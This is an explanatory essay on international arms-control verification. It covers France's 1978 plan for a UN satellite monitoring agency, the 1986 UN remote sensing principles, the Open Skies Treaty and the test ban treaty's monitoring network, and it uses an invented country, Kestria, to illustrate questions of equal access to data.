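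Richard Leghorn, an American air force officer and reconnaissance specialist, suggested giving satellites to the UN in 1955, two years before the first launch. On 25 May 1978, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing announced a French plan for a UN satellite monitoring agency at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. According to Ushioda (1992), in *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law*, it was the only formal proposal for such a body that the UN had discussed at length.

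### What France proposed

The agency would collect, process and distribute information from satellites. One of its two jobs would be to help monitor disarmament agreements. For treaties already in force, its staff would identify those that satellites could help check and offer the agency's services, which every party to the treaty would have to accept. Either superpower could therefore have kept the agency out of SALT. For future treaties, the agency would draft standard clauses that negotiators could adopt.

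The agency's other job was to investigate particular situations. A state could report to the agency if it had good reason to think another state was breaking an agreement they shared or endangering its security. The agency would then need the other state's consent to investigate. The UN Security Council could also use its power under Article 34 of the UN Charter to investigate disputes, subject to the usual vetoes.

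This consent rule looks odd for satellites, which need nobody's permission to pass overhead. Suppose that Kestria, the small invented country with no space programme, suspects a larger neighbour of massing rocket launchers behind the border. The neighbour refuses consent, so Kestria has to win over the Security Council. A superpower with the same suspicion would take the photograph itself. The rule would therefore have made investigations harder to get for the states most likely to need them, though it would also have protected states from accusation. It answers part of the charge of digital colonialism, because a weak state could have refused this monitor, which it could not do with American or Soviet satellites.

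France expected members to fund the agency through compulsory contributions, as they do the UN, and through voluntary ones. States that used the agency to monitor their own agreements would also pay fees. Voluntary contributions could include equipment and services, so a superpower could have contributed photographs instead of money. That would have saved the agency money but made it more dependent on the supplier.

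An arbitration committee would hear disputes that the parties could not settle peacefully by other means, including disputes between a state and the agency. France had not yet drafted the clause, but the outline contained no exceptions, which made it more generous than the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement. An accused state might therefore have been able to contest the agency's interpretation of a photograph.

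France thought satellites too complicated and expensive to start with, so it divided the agency's growth into three stages:

1. The agency would have a centre for processing images supplied by the states that owned satellites.
2. It would add receiving stations linked directly to those states' satellites.
3. It would have its own satellites.

In the first stage, a government could look through its images and leave some out before handing them over. This would be harder in the second stage because the satellite would transmit straight to the agency's station, though the government would still aim the camera. Spain pointed out that while some satellites sent pictures by radio, others dropped capsules of exposed film, which gave better resolution. A receiving station would have got nothing from the capsules.

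### The vote and the replies

On 14 December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0, with 18 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and commission a study. The United States was the only Western country to abstain, and according to Dorn the other abstentions came from the Soviet bloc. The resolution did not commit any state to building anything. The proposal's first stage depended on American and Soviet satellites, and both countries had abstained.

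Thirty-eight governments sent replies, which the Secretary-General published as the United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979). The Soviet Union did not reply, and Romania was the only Warsaw Pact member that did. Most of the replies were favourable, many were very short, and no government offered money in its reply.

Austria made the strongest case for the agency. It described the "de facto exclusion of almost all States" from observing nuclear forces that threatened everyone, and called this a main reason why so many governments distrusted the nuclear powers. (Dorn credits these words to Australia, which sent no reply.) Austria also argued that the agency would serve the superpowers' own interests. In a crisis, a government that interprets its own photographs while expecting the worst of its enemy may start a war by mistake,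 and an independent interpretation could prevent this. This would require the agency to have its own analysis centre, with experts who took no political instructions.

Romania and Yugoslavia wanted equality among members. Romania asked that all states involved in a disarmament measure have access to the data "on an equal footing", and that the agency send its results to every government and to the public. It also wanted the most heavily armed countries to lend the agency satellites free of charge. Yugoslavia called for equal access to all the agency's information and the widest possible democracy in its decisions. It also wanted the agency's activities to be acceptable to the countries under observation. This could easily conflict with equal access, because a government that would let a UN analyst see its air bases might well object if every neighbour received the pictures.

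Spain noticed this danger and asked for ways to stop members from using the data to threaten anyone's security, but its main concern was independence from the satellite owners. It called the early arrangements "far from perfect" and wrote that only the third stage would make the agency fully effective. To be fully autonomous, the agency would launch its own satellites, receive their signals, and process and interpret the images. Spain also wanted it to have its own rockets and launching bases, which France had not mentioned. Of all the governments' proposals, Spain's would have done the most to reduce dependence on the satellite owners, and it would have been by far the most expensive.

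Cuba opposed the plan, writing that monitoring must not become interference in states' internal affairs and that each disarmament measure should have its own means of monitoring, acceptable to the parties. It also argued that a general agency might delay better measures. Cuba had reasons to be wary of foreign inspection. In 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed to let the Red Cross oversee the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Cuba refused. But Cuba could have refused an investigation by the French agency, which needed a state's consent, whereas American reconnaissance continued without it.

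### What the experts found

The Secretary-General's group included experts from Argentina, France, India, Indonesia, Romania, Sweden and Tunisia. According to its interim findings in the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), satellites that could distinguish objects 3 to 5 metres across would reveal large weapon systems and facilities. Describing most types of weapon fairly correctly would require a resolution of about half a metre. Only a few national systems could achieve that, and civilian satellites were not yet good enough to monitor either arms control or crises.

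The experts judged that even good satellite pictures could not help check the treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. They thought pictures could help check the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only alongside the IAEA's work.

The main legal finding of the group's final report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), was that nothing in general international law, including space law, prohibits an international organisation from monitoring by satellite. Ushioda quotes this finding in a detailed analysis of the report.

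Fitting the agency into existing treaties was harder. The Antarctic Treaty reserves inspection to certain parties and requires their unanimous agreement to any amendment. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground has no verification clause. For such cases, the experts proposed that the agency's founding treaty let any member use the agency as if it were its own national technical means. A country without satellites could then have monitored compliance through the agency, as the superpowers did with their own satellites, without anyone amending the old treaties.

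The experts disagreed with France about the agency's legal form. France had wanted a specialised agency of the UN, like the World Health Organization, but such agencies work with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and this one would deal with security. Putting it under the Security Council would have exposed it to the veto, and a General Assembly resolution seemed too informal a basis for such sensitive work. Ushioda concludes that the experts leaned towards the IAEA's arrangement, in which a separate treaty creates the body and that body reports to the General Assembly.

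They also relaxed the consent rule. Members could give general consent to observation when they joined, and the agency would need a special agreement only with states that had not done so. A government would then decide before any accusation arose, when it had less reason to refuse. If Kestria's neighbour had given general consent on joining, it could not later have blocked an investigation.

The experts concluded that even the third stage would cost well under one percent of the world's annual military spending. According to Peace Magazine's *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, that cost covered a system of four satellites.

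### The American objections

The best case against the agency is still the April 1979 reply to the Secretary-General in which the United States called it "neither feasible nor desirable" in the foreseeable future.

The agency would need a way to decide where to point its cameras, how to assess the pictures and who should see them. American officials expected members to reserve these decisions for a governing body instead of leaving them to the staff. If that body needed consensus, it would soon be paralysed. If it voted, many states would refuse to let a majority decide matters so close to their security. Britain, which was friendlier to the plan, also asked who would choose the areas to observe. The independent experts Austria proposed would have helped assess the pictures but not choose the targets.

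The IAEA, whose charter Egypt suggested borrowing from, is a counterexample to this objection. Its Board votes on breaches, and most states that dislike its decisions have remained members. But the Board has never had to vote on American or Russian warheads, so the objection is strong against an agency that monitors the superpowers and much weaker against one that monitors a ceasefire line between two small countries.

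The Americans next predicted that the agency's judgements would be politicised. Members would quarrel in public about who was cheating, and people would lose faith in arms control. The agency's negotiated verdicts would also differ from governments' own intelligence findings. Alva Myrdal, a Swedish disarmament expert, had already offered one remedy in 1974, when she argued that one body should investigate and another should judge. France's outline was close to this, since it had the agency distribute information and did not mention declaring a breach. A Swedish plan of the 1980s for a European centre went further and left all interpretation to national governments. That would avoid a political verdict, but Kestria would again have only two analysts to interpret thousands of photographs.

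The complaint about differing verdicts also depends on the national intelligence being right. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the Security Council satellite pictures of vehicles at an Iraqi munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was clearing away banned weapons before an inspection. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, replied that the movements could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Austria had described this kind of misreading in 1979. The disagreement was useful in this case, even though Blix's doubts did not prevent the war.

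Leaked data was a more serious problem. Many of the agency's members would not be parties to the treaty it was monitoring, yet they might see sensitive pictures. The Americans thought that limits on access would be hard to agree on and probably impossible to enforce. Images supplied by the superpowers would also show how good their satellites were and help treaty violators hide from them. Canada observed that satellites tend to record more than any one treaty requires. Later critics cited by Ushioda warned that pictures taken for verification are also useful for choosing targets. Romania's demand for publication would have made the problem worse. Dupuy took the opposite view in *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency for the Control*, arguing that the agency would lower tension by reducing the amount of secret information in the world.

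The experts suspected that this objection would weaken over time, because governments might change their minds about what was sensitive once many of them had satellites. That has largely happened. Companies now sell pictures of military bases, and the UN's 1986 principles on remote sensing accept that civilian satellites may photograph a country without its consent. But the objection still explains why the first stage was unrealistic in 1979. France was asking two rivals to give some of their most closely guarded intelligence to an organisation that each would have expected the other to spy on.

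American officials also doubted that the agency could interpret its images, because analysts need long experience and often other intelligence. The experts partly agreed, writing that crisis images would often require additional information. The objection about experience is weaker now. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate SKI (2000) published a workflow for an IAEA imagery unit that would buy commercial images, interpret them and combine the work with field inspection. International staff can learn this skill, or the organisation can hire people who have it. The objection about other intelligence is stronger. The IAEA can compare a photograph with a state's declarations and its own inspectors' notes, whereas the agency France proposed would usually have had only the photograph.

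The last objection was cost, which the Americans put at "possibly equal to the entire present United Nations budget". This is compatible with the experts' figure, because each side chose the comparison that suited it. Around 1980 the UN's regular budget was roughly half a billion dollars a year and world military spending was roughly 500 billion, so an agency that cost as much as the whole UN would have taken only about a tenth of one percent of military spending. That would have been cheap for a defence ministry, but the UN's members, many of them poor, would have had to pay for the agency, and it might have doubled their UN contributions.

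In place of the agency, the United States recommended that the parties to each agreement do their own verification. Cuba had asked for much the same thing. Under this approach, a country without satellites would have no way to verify an agreement from orbit.

### How much access each stage would have given

The stages differ more than their sequence suggests. The ratings below apply the four levels of access to France's outline. They assume that all members would have received the agency's results, although France had not settled that question.

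| Stage | Data | Tools | Analysis | Decision and recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing centre | Poor: owners choose which images to supply | Poor: a shared centre, but no satellites or stations | Good: an international staff reads the images | Mixed: arbitration, but no control over the cameras |
| Receiving stations | Fair: owners can filter less, but still aim the cameras | Fair: shared stations | Good | Mixed: owners can still cut off the supply |
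| Own satellites | Good | Good in common, though no member owns a satellite | Good | Fair: members choose the targets, subject to consent |

Analysis improves most in the first stage, which is also the cheapest. A staff that answered to all the members could have told Kestria what a photograph showed, even though someone else had taken it. But the staff could not have known about images they had not received. If the Soviet Union had supplied forty pictures of a missile field and withheld one more, the centre might have issued a wrong report in good faith.

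Spain recognised that the agency would control where to look only in the third stage. Even then it would have needed rockets, and Spain listed only European, Soviet and American ones as candidates, so a few states could still have delayed a replacement satellite. France's proposal also made no provision for training members' own analysts. However good the agency's equipment, Kestria's defence ministry would have remained as dependent on outside expertise as before, though the experts would have worked for an agency that Kestria helped govern.

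### Why nobody built it

Support at the UN grew slightly even as the project slowed. In December 1979 the General Assembly approved the full study by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions, and the two superpowers again abstained. The second special session on disarmament was supposed to review the resulting report in 1982 but postponed the review. That December France obtained a resolution, passed by 126 votes to 9 with 11 abstentions, asking the Secretary-General how to carry out the institutional part of the report. The Soviet Union and its allies now voted against it instead of abstaining, arguing that the agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. The United States and Cuba abstained.

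In October 1983 the Secretary-General answered that the General Assembly would first have to choose a process and a legal framework, and that the participating states would have to negotiate most of the details. Four years later, Dorn found that the Assembly had not formally considered the proposal since then. Some supporters had also become less enthusiastic. The Netherlands, which had welcomed the proposal in 1979, told the 1982 session that the plan could cause serious political, practical and financial problems in the short term.

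The superpowers' refusal is the usual explanation for the plan's failure. It explains why the first two stages failed, because the General Assembly could not make the United States share its satellite photographs, but it explains the failure of the third stage less well. In 1977 Abram Chayes, William Epstein and Theodore Taylor had proposed a satellite consortium of about a dozen non-nuclear states, possibly including Canada, Japan, Sweden, Mexico, Nigeria and Tanzania, and expected the superpowers to launch its satellites at first. By the mid-1980s Europe had the Ariane rocket and France had SPOT, a civilian observation satellite, so the superpowers' help was no longer essential. The 126 governments that voted for the plan could have begun a modest version on their own, but they would have had to pay for it. Pugwash (1980), the scientists' disarmament movement, had studied such an agency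 and did not expect it soon because of its "great cost and other difficulties".

Countries that could afford satellites had less need to share them. In 1984 France and West Germany considered a joint military reconnaissance satellite. A national or European system would let its owners photograph whatever they chose without a vote in a UN committee.

In 1988 the Soviet Union reversed its position and joined Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia in endorsing an international monitoring agency based on the French idea. It also offered to consider launching the agency's satellites on Soviet rockets. Dorn had seen no sign that the Reagan administration would follow, and the Soviet Union dissolved within four years. Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, urged the UN to revive the plan for regional conflicts, using both civilian and military satellites, but governments did not take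 it up.

### What partly took its place

Commercial satellites now provide much of what the agency was meant to provide. SPOT began selling pictures in 1986, but their 10-metre resolution was too coarse for the experts' purposes. An American company began selling one-metre images around 2000, and several firms now offer resolutions of about 30 centimetres, sharper than the half metre the experts wanted for identifying weapons. Kestria can order a picture of its neighbour's base without asking either superpower. It still has to pay for the picture and find someone to interpret it, and the company or the government that licenses it may object.

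Western Europe built something close to the first stage. The Western European Union, a defence alliance, opened a satellite centre near Madrid in the early 1990s, and the European Union took over the centre, now known as SatCen, in 2002. According to SatCen's *Annual Report 2024*, it works for member states and EU institutions, supplies data to the headquarters of EU missions, and trains people to use its products. Small members such as Malta get analysis they could hardly afford alone, as well as training, which France's outline lacked. Countries outside the EU, including most of those that voted for the UN agency, have no such entitlement.

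The UN now has satellite image analysts, but they have no role in verifying treaties. Its satellite programme, UNOSAT, belongs to the training and research institute UNITAR and interprets images for UN bodies, including images of Gaza. UNOSAT's *Brief on the use of The International Charter Space and Major Disasters* (2008) describes how, since 2003, UN relief staff have received information processed from satellites that belong to others. This is the first stage of the French plan applied to floods and earthquakes, where the owners have little reason to withhold images. For treaties, the closest equivalent to the proposed French agency is the nuclear test ban's monitoring network, which detects explosions instead of photographing weapons.

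The UN's purchasing of satellite images is still scattered. The *IPEO Project Concept*, from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), proposes a single hub to buy very high-resolution images for the whole UN system under shared licences. These licences would allow "some degree of sharing" with selected developing countries, much less than the equal access that Romania and Yugoslavia asked for in 1979.

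## Images from space and aircraft: the 1986 UN principles and the Open Skies Treaty

While governments debated France's plan for a UN satellite monitoring agency, members of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space disagreed about satellite pictures of farmland and mineral deposits, including whether taking them required the photographed country's consent and who could see them. In 1986 the General Assembly adopted principles under which states may take such pictures freely and the photographed country may have copies at a reasonable price. In 1992 a group of European and North American states signed the Open Skies Treaty, which lets each party photograph the others from aircraft that all of them may inspect.

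### The dispute over consent

In 1972 the United States launched Landsat, the first civilian satellite for surveying land. Its pictures were too coarse to show a tank, but they helped geologists look for ore and traders estimate harvests. Suppose a foreign mining company studies pictures of Kestria's mountains and finds signs of copper. Kestria's government has never seen the pictures, so it sells the drilling rights for a fraction of their value. The company has broken no law, but this is closer to what critics of data colonialism describe than a missile count is, because the company has profited from data about another country.

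In 1974 Argentina and Brazil proposed a treaty that would have banned surveying a country's natural resources from space without its consent. The Soviet Union and France offered a milder joint draft the same year. It let a state observe freely but required the observed state's consent before publishing findings about its resources. The United States replied in 1975 with a draft that required no consent for either observing or publishing. On 19 May 1978, six days before France's president announced the monitoring agency, the Soviet Union and eight allies, including Cuba, Poland and Mongolia, signed a convention in Moscow. According to Dupuy, it required the photographed state's explicit consent before anyone passed on data about its territory and resources.

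In 1981, Dupuy listed the Soviet bloc and some developing countries as wanting to limit the sharing of satellite pictures, and the United States, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden as wanting as much sharing as possible. The first group argued that a country's sovereignty over natural resources such as copper should extend to information about where they lie. Sweden's delegate answered that limits on sharing would only increase the lead of the states that owned satellites. That was a fair point, since those states would have the pictures under any rule except a ban on taking them. But published pictures are most useful to people who can interpret them, and Dupuy noted that most states lacked the technical knowledge to do so. Open sharing would have given Kestria and the mining company the same pictures, but perhaps only the company had geologists who could use them.

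Spy satellites caused much less argument by then. Dupuy suggested that governments tolerated them because the two superpowers kept the pictures to themselves.

Both sides could quote Article I of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding agreement of space law. It requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development, and leaves all states free to do so on a basis of equality. Supporters of consent could argue that pictures which help a company underpay a poor government do not benefit all countries. Opponents could answer that the article gives nobody a right to forbid anything. The clause on benefits, like the promise of nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, does not specify who owes what to whom.

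### The compromise of 1986

Dorn reports that the committee's legal subcommittee finally rejected the proposals from supporters of consent, and in December 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Principles Relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space* without a vote. The fifteen principles are set out in a resolution, which does not bind states as a treaty would.

Principle XII gives the photographed country, the "sensed State", access to data about its territory instead of a veto. It can get raw and processed data as soon as they exist, "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms". It can also get, on the same terms, any available analysis of its territory held by a state with a remote sensing programme. If a foreign government had commissioned a study of Kestria's copper from satellite pictures, Kestria could ask to buy it.

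This right is weaker than it looks, because Kestria does not get the pictures before the mining company does and the principles do not define a reasonable cost. No one has to tell Kestria that a particular picture exists. The photographing state informs the UN Secretary-General about its programme and gives affected countries further information if they ask. Kestria can also request consultations, but these are meant to offer it a part in the work, and the satellite keeps photographing in the meantime. Principle IV forbids remote sensing that harms the sensed state's "legitimate rights and interests", which partly reflects the failed demand for consent. But the principles create no body to decide when harm has occurred, and they leave disputes to "established procedures".

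The duties are firmer where lives are at risk. A state that has data useful to a country facing a natural disaster must send that country the data as promptly as possible, and this principle does not mention a price.

For arms control, the definition in Principle I matters more than any of the rights, because it limits remote sensing to observation for managing natural resources, land use and environmental protection. Kestria can therefore claim access to a picture that a civilian satellite took to map its forests, but not to one that a spy satellite took of its missile base. According to Dorn, the United States defended its reconnaissance satellites at the UN in the early 1960s by arguing that military and civilian photography from space were indistinguishable. The 1986 definition distinguishes them by purpose, but people in the photographed country can't tell from the ground why a picture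 was taken.

### The 1996 declaration on benefits

Developing countries wanted more from the Outer Space Treaty than copies of images. For over five years they pressed the legal subcommittee for a text that would give them preferential treatment and redistribute the gains from space activities. Industrialised countries replied that they already voluntarily paid for a good deal of training and joint work. In 1995 Germany and France presented a draft declaration based on the idea that cooperation should benefit both sides.

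The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on International Cooperation in the Exploration and Use of Outer Space*, which members adopted without a vote in December 1996, is much closer to the industrialised countries' view. In it, members repeated the benefit clause and agreed that states should take particular account of developing countries' needs. But they also left states "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in cooperation, and called for exchanges of technology "on a mutually acceptable basis". A state that dislikes the terms can therefore decline to share. The declaration did not loosen the export controls that had blocked Russia's transfer of rocket technology to India.

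This result is defensible, because a resolution could not have forced anyone to hand over satellites, and a text that demanded it would probably have failed. Even so, the declaration only set an aim where it might have created an entitlement. A country that wanted its own means of observation still had to buy them, build them or persuade an owner to help.

### Who can buy a picture

Private operators did most remote sensing by 2001, according to Andem's *Protection of the Sovereign Rights of the Sensed States* (2001). Principle XIV makes states responsible for what their companies do, but the right to analysis in Principle XII covers only analysis that a state holds. A mining company's private study of Kestria therefore seems to fall outside that right. The *Proceedings of the IISL/ECSL Symposium* (2005), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, concern whether states should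 review the principles, but the 1986 text still stands.

In some respects, practice has gone further than the principles require. The United States has provided Landsat images free since 2008, and the European Union offers 10-metre resolution images from its Sentinel satellites to anyone with an internet connection. These are detailed enough to track a harvest or the growth of a mine. A 1992 US law also requires licensed companies to supply any foreign government with unenhanced data on that government's territory on reasonable terms. This gives part of Principle XII legal force in a country with many of the leading sellers.

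The seller's government can restrict access to sharp pictures. American licences allow Washington to limit what companies photograph or sell for reasons of national security or foreign policy. In October 2001, when it began bombing Afghanistan, the US government bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite, instead of invoking this power. Journalists and aid agencies could not get the pictures. In March 2025, it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial pictures that it had been supplying through a government programme and that Ukraine had come to rely on during the war. It restored access within days.

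A 1996 US law bars American companies from selling pictures of Israel that are sharper than those on sale from other countries. Regulators set the limit at two metres for over twenty years, then lowered it to 40 centimetres in 2020. The law gave Israel a mild version of the protection that Argentina and Brazil had wanted for every country. Kestria has no ally with a similar law, so anyone can buy detailed pictures of its bases. The 1986 principles make no provision for this inequality because they were written as if all photographed states were in the same position.

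### How an Open Skies flight works

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Khrushchev called it a "bald espionage plot", according to Dorn. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating in 1990. The Pact dissolved in 1991, and in March 1992 its former members or their successor states signed the Open Skies Treaty with the NATO countries. It took effect ten years later.

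Under Article III of the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002), each party may fly over another as many times as the other may fly over it. Large countries have to accept more flights than small ones. The original annual quotas were 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. The visitors give at least 72 hours' notice of their arrival and then present a route, which may pass over any point in the country. The host can ask for changes for reasons such as bad weather or a closed airfield, but not to keep the aircraft away from a base.

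The treaty caps image resolution at 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for heat sensors and 3 metres for radar. Images at these limits are sharp enough to identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021), but the caps deny a technically advanced country most of its advantage. The sensors must also be "commercially available to all States Parties", so a government could not bring a camera that the other parties were unable to buy. By contrast, members of the supplier groups for nuclear and missile technology agree on what to keep from others.

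Nobody has to take the owner's word for what the equipment can do. The annexes, which appear in full in Likumi.lv's *Treaty on Open Skies*, from Latvia's database of laws, set out two inspections:

1. Before a type of aircraft enters service, every party may send up to four people to examine it, usually with a total of no more than forty. They have up to three eight-hour periods on the ground, and the owner must open panels that hide any part of a sensor. The aircraft then flies over painted black and white bars of known width. Since a camera sees finer detail from lower down, the results determine the lowest height at which the crew may use it. If the inspectors and the owner disagree about the report, the aircraft may not make observation flights.
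2. Before each flight, up to ten inspectors from the host country may spend eight hours checking that the aircraft still matches the certified one. They may use X-ray and ultrasound equipment to look for hidden devices, and the host can prohibit the flight if the visitors cannot account for what they find.

The host may also require the visitors to use the host's aircraft. In that case, the visitors inspect the sensors before the flight and direct them during it. A party without a suitable aircraft may use another party's.

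Both the observing country and the host have people on board, and nobody may transmit data from the aircraft. After landing, the crew seals the film or tape in front of both sides. The host gets a copy, and any other treaty member can buy one, so Portugal can get a picture of a Russian air base without sending anyone to Russia. Members may use the data only for the treaty's purposes, but no inspection could show that an air force had never used a picture to choose targets.

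### Equal votes and unsettled complaints

Disputes go to the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, where every party has a seat and can put matters on the agenda. The commission decides by consensus, so small states have as much formal power as large ones, but a complaint against a party cannot succeed without that party's agreement. The commission normally keeps its proceedings confidential.

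The Congressional Research Service (2016), which advises the US Congress, listed American complaints that Russia had refused flights over Chechnya and restricted them over Moscow and near the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The United States raised these complaints in the treaty's commission without result. The treaty requires aircraft to stay ten kilometres from the border of any state outside it. Russia applied this rule to Abkhazia and South Ossetia because it had recognised them as independent states in 2008. Georgia and most other governments regard them as part of Georgia, a party to the treaty, so in their view the rule does not apply.

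Georgia also had a veto. BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, reported that Georgia would not accept any quota distribution that included a flight Russia had requested over Georgian territory. The parties made no ordinary quota flights in 2018, and did not agree on quotas for 2019 until that October. Few arms control bodies give a country of under four million people such leverage over Russia and the United States, but when Georgia used it, all the other parties lost a year of flights.

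### The withdrawals and what is left

By 2019 the parties had made more than 1,500 flights. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian violations. It could do without the flights because its satellites were better than anything the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times (2021) quoted two researchers in Hamburg who called the American exit an important loss for NATO's European members, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites.

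Russia then asked the remaining NATO members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of Russia to Washington, but it did not get the assurances it wanted. President Putin signed the withdrawal bill that June, and the withdrawal took effect in December (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). Russia's worry was reasonable, since the United States might have received pictures of Russian bases while Russia could no longer fly over American ones. Sharing data equally among the parties had been acceptable only while the two largest both accepted inspection.

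The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 remaining parties, most of them NATO members. The parties still conduct observation flights. Mondo's *Njemački „erbas“ od ponedjeljka nad BiH* announced that Canada would observe Bosnia and Herzegovina from a German Airbus at the end of August 2026, with Norwegian and Swedish representatives. A week later, according to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026), Romania was to lead another flight with Spain, Portugal and the Benelux countries in its Antonov An-30, a Soviet propeller aircraft designed in the 1960s. Bosnian specialists were to check the sensors before both flights. The rules for sharing and inspecting aircraft evidently work between friendly countries, but these countries have the least need to check on each other.

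Belarus stayed in the treaty. *Беларусь остаётся участницей Договора об открытом небе*, from the Belarusian broadcaster СТВ, quotes a foreign ministry official as saying that Belarus repeatedly asked other parties about renting an observation aircraft, and that they refused to discuss it in the current military and political situation. They had reason to refuse, because Russia had used Belarusian territory to invade Ukraine in 2022. But the treaty gives each party a right to use another's aircraft while leaving the arrangements to the parties involved, so a country without an aircraft depends on another party's goodwill, even under rules that favour equality.

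### The two solutions on the four levels of access

| Level | 1986 principles | Open Skies Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fair for civilian pictures of a state's own territory; no right to military ones | Good: every party may buy copies from every flight |
| Tools | Poor: help only on terms the owner accepts | Good for parties with aircraft; others must borrow |
| Analysis | Poor: a right to buy some existing studies, but no shared analysts | Poor: each party interprets its own copies |
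| Decision and recourse | Poor: no veto and no body to hear complaints | Mixed: an equal vote, but any party can block a decision |

Neither arrangement offers much help with analysis, but a shortage of analysts matters less under Open Skies. A few dozen flights a year produce far fewer pictures than satellites do, so Kestria's two analysts might keep up with the relevant ones.

Companies now sell satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimetres, finer than the treaty permits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A government that only wants to see a base can buy such a picture more easily than it can organise a flight. But if Kestria accuses its neighbour based on a purchased picture, the neighbour can claim that somebody altered it. It would struggle to say that about an Open Skies picture, because its own officers would have inspected the camera, sat in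 the aircraft and watched the crew seal the film.

The charge of digital colonialism fits the 1986 principles much better than it fits the Open Skies Treaty. Under the principles, foreigners can photograph a country without its consent, and the country can then buy copies. A party to Open Skies has agreed to be observed, can observe the other parties in return, and can leave on six months' notice. The main objection to Open Skies is that most of the world is outside it. No African or Latin American state is a party, and a new applicant needs the approval of every existing member.

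Other regions could use the same method without joining the Open Skies Treaty. Hungary and Romania, neighbours with a long quarrel over the Hungarian minority in Transylvania, signed their own open skies agreement in 1991, before the treaty existed. It let each country observe the other from the air four times a year without needing a satellite.

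## The nuclear test ban: equal rights to monitoring data

The Open Skies Treaty gives a few dozen countries equal access to aerial images of one another's territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extends the idea to almost the whole world. It bans all nuclear explosions, and its verification article, the clearest legal statement of equal access in arms control, entitles every party to all the data from a global network of sensors built to detect such explosions.

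The treaty is still not in force, although 188 countries have signed it and 179 have ratified it. It takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying (Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023), and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The sensors already operate under a preparatory commission known as the CTBTO, and the signatories receive the data, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

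### What Article IV promises

Article IV, paragraph 4 of the test ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023) gives all parties an "equal right of verification" and an "equal obligation to accept verification", whatever their technical and financial means. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test ban would give the United States the same duty to accept inspections as Kestria.

The rest of the article turns this principle into tasks for the treaty's secretariat. Under paragraph 14(e), the secretariat must make all data, raw and processed, available to every party. The raw data matter because a country that sees only processed results has to trust whoever processed them. Paragraph 14(f) requires "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything in storage, so Kestria could recheck old recordings when a new suspicion arose. Under paragraph 14(k), any party can ask for the secretariat's techniques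 for processing and analysing the data.

The treaty's protocol also lets a party write its own criteria for filtering out earthquakes and have the data centre apply them automatically, free of charge. A party can also send the centre its own software to run on the data, free if the work is reasonable. These are almost exactly the rights that Kestria lacked under the invented missile treaty, though even with them, its own people would have to write the criteria or the software.

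Paragraph 12 is weaker. The parties promise to promote the "fullest possible exchange" of verification technologies, a phrase as vague here as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But this promise is easier to keep, because suppliers have much less reason to withhold a seismometer, which can't be used to make a bomb.

### How the network works and who pays

The complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The 170 seismic stations record waves that travel through the ground. Eleven hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations pick up very low sound in the air. These three types can locate an explosion, but a large chemical explosion can look much like a small nuclear one. The 80 radionuclide stations can confirm that an explosion was nuclear by collecting radioactive dust, and half of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases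 such as xenon, which can leak from an underground test.

The negotiators designed the network to detect explosions of one kiloton or more, roughly a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb. Johnson (2009), a campaigner who reported on the negotiations from Geneva, explains in the history *Unfinished Business* that they chose this threshold to control costs. The scientists expected the network to detect many smaller explosions too.

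Host countries own and operate the stations, under the secretariat's authority. If Kestria hosted one, its technicians would run it and Kestria would receive the data from all the others. The stations transmit to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes the data and distributes the results. Each country can set up a national data centre, an office that receives and interprets this material for the government. The protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the parties, so the Vienna centre never declares that a country has tested a bomb.

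Members pay according to the UN's scale of contributions, so rich countries pay most of the budget, which was $139 million in 2025. The standard data products cost members nothing extra. Under one treaty clause, a member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote, but the clause does not cut off its access to data.

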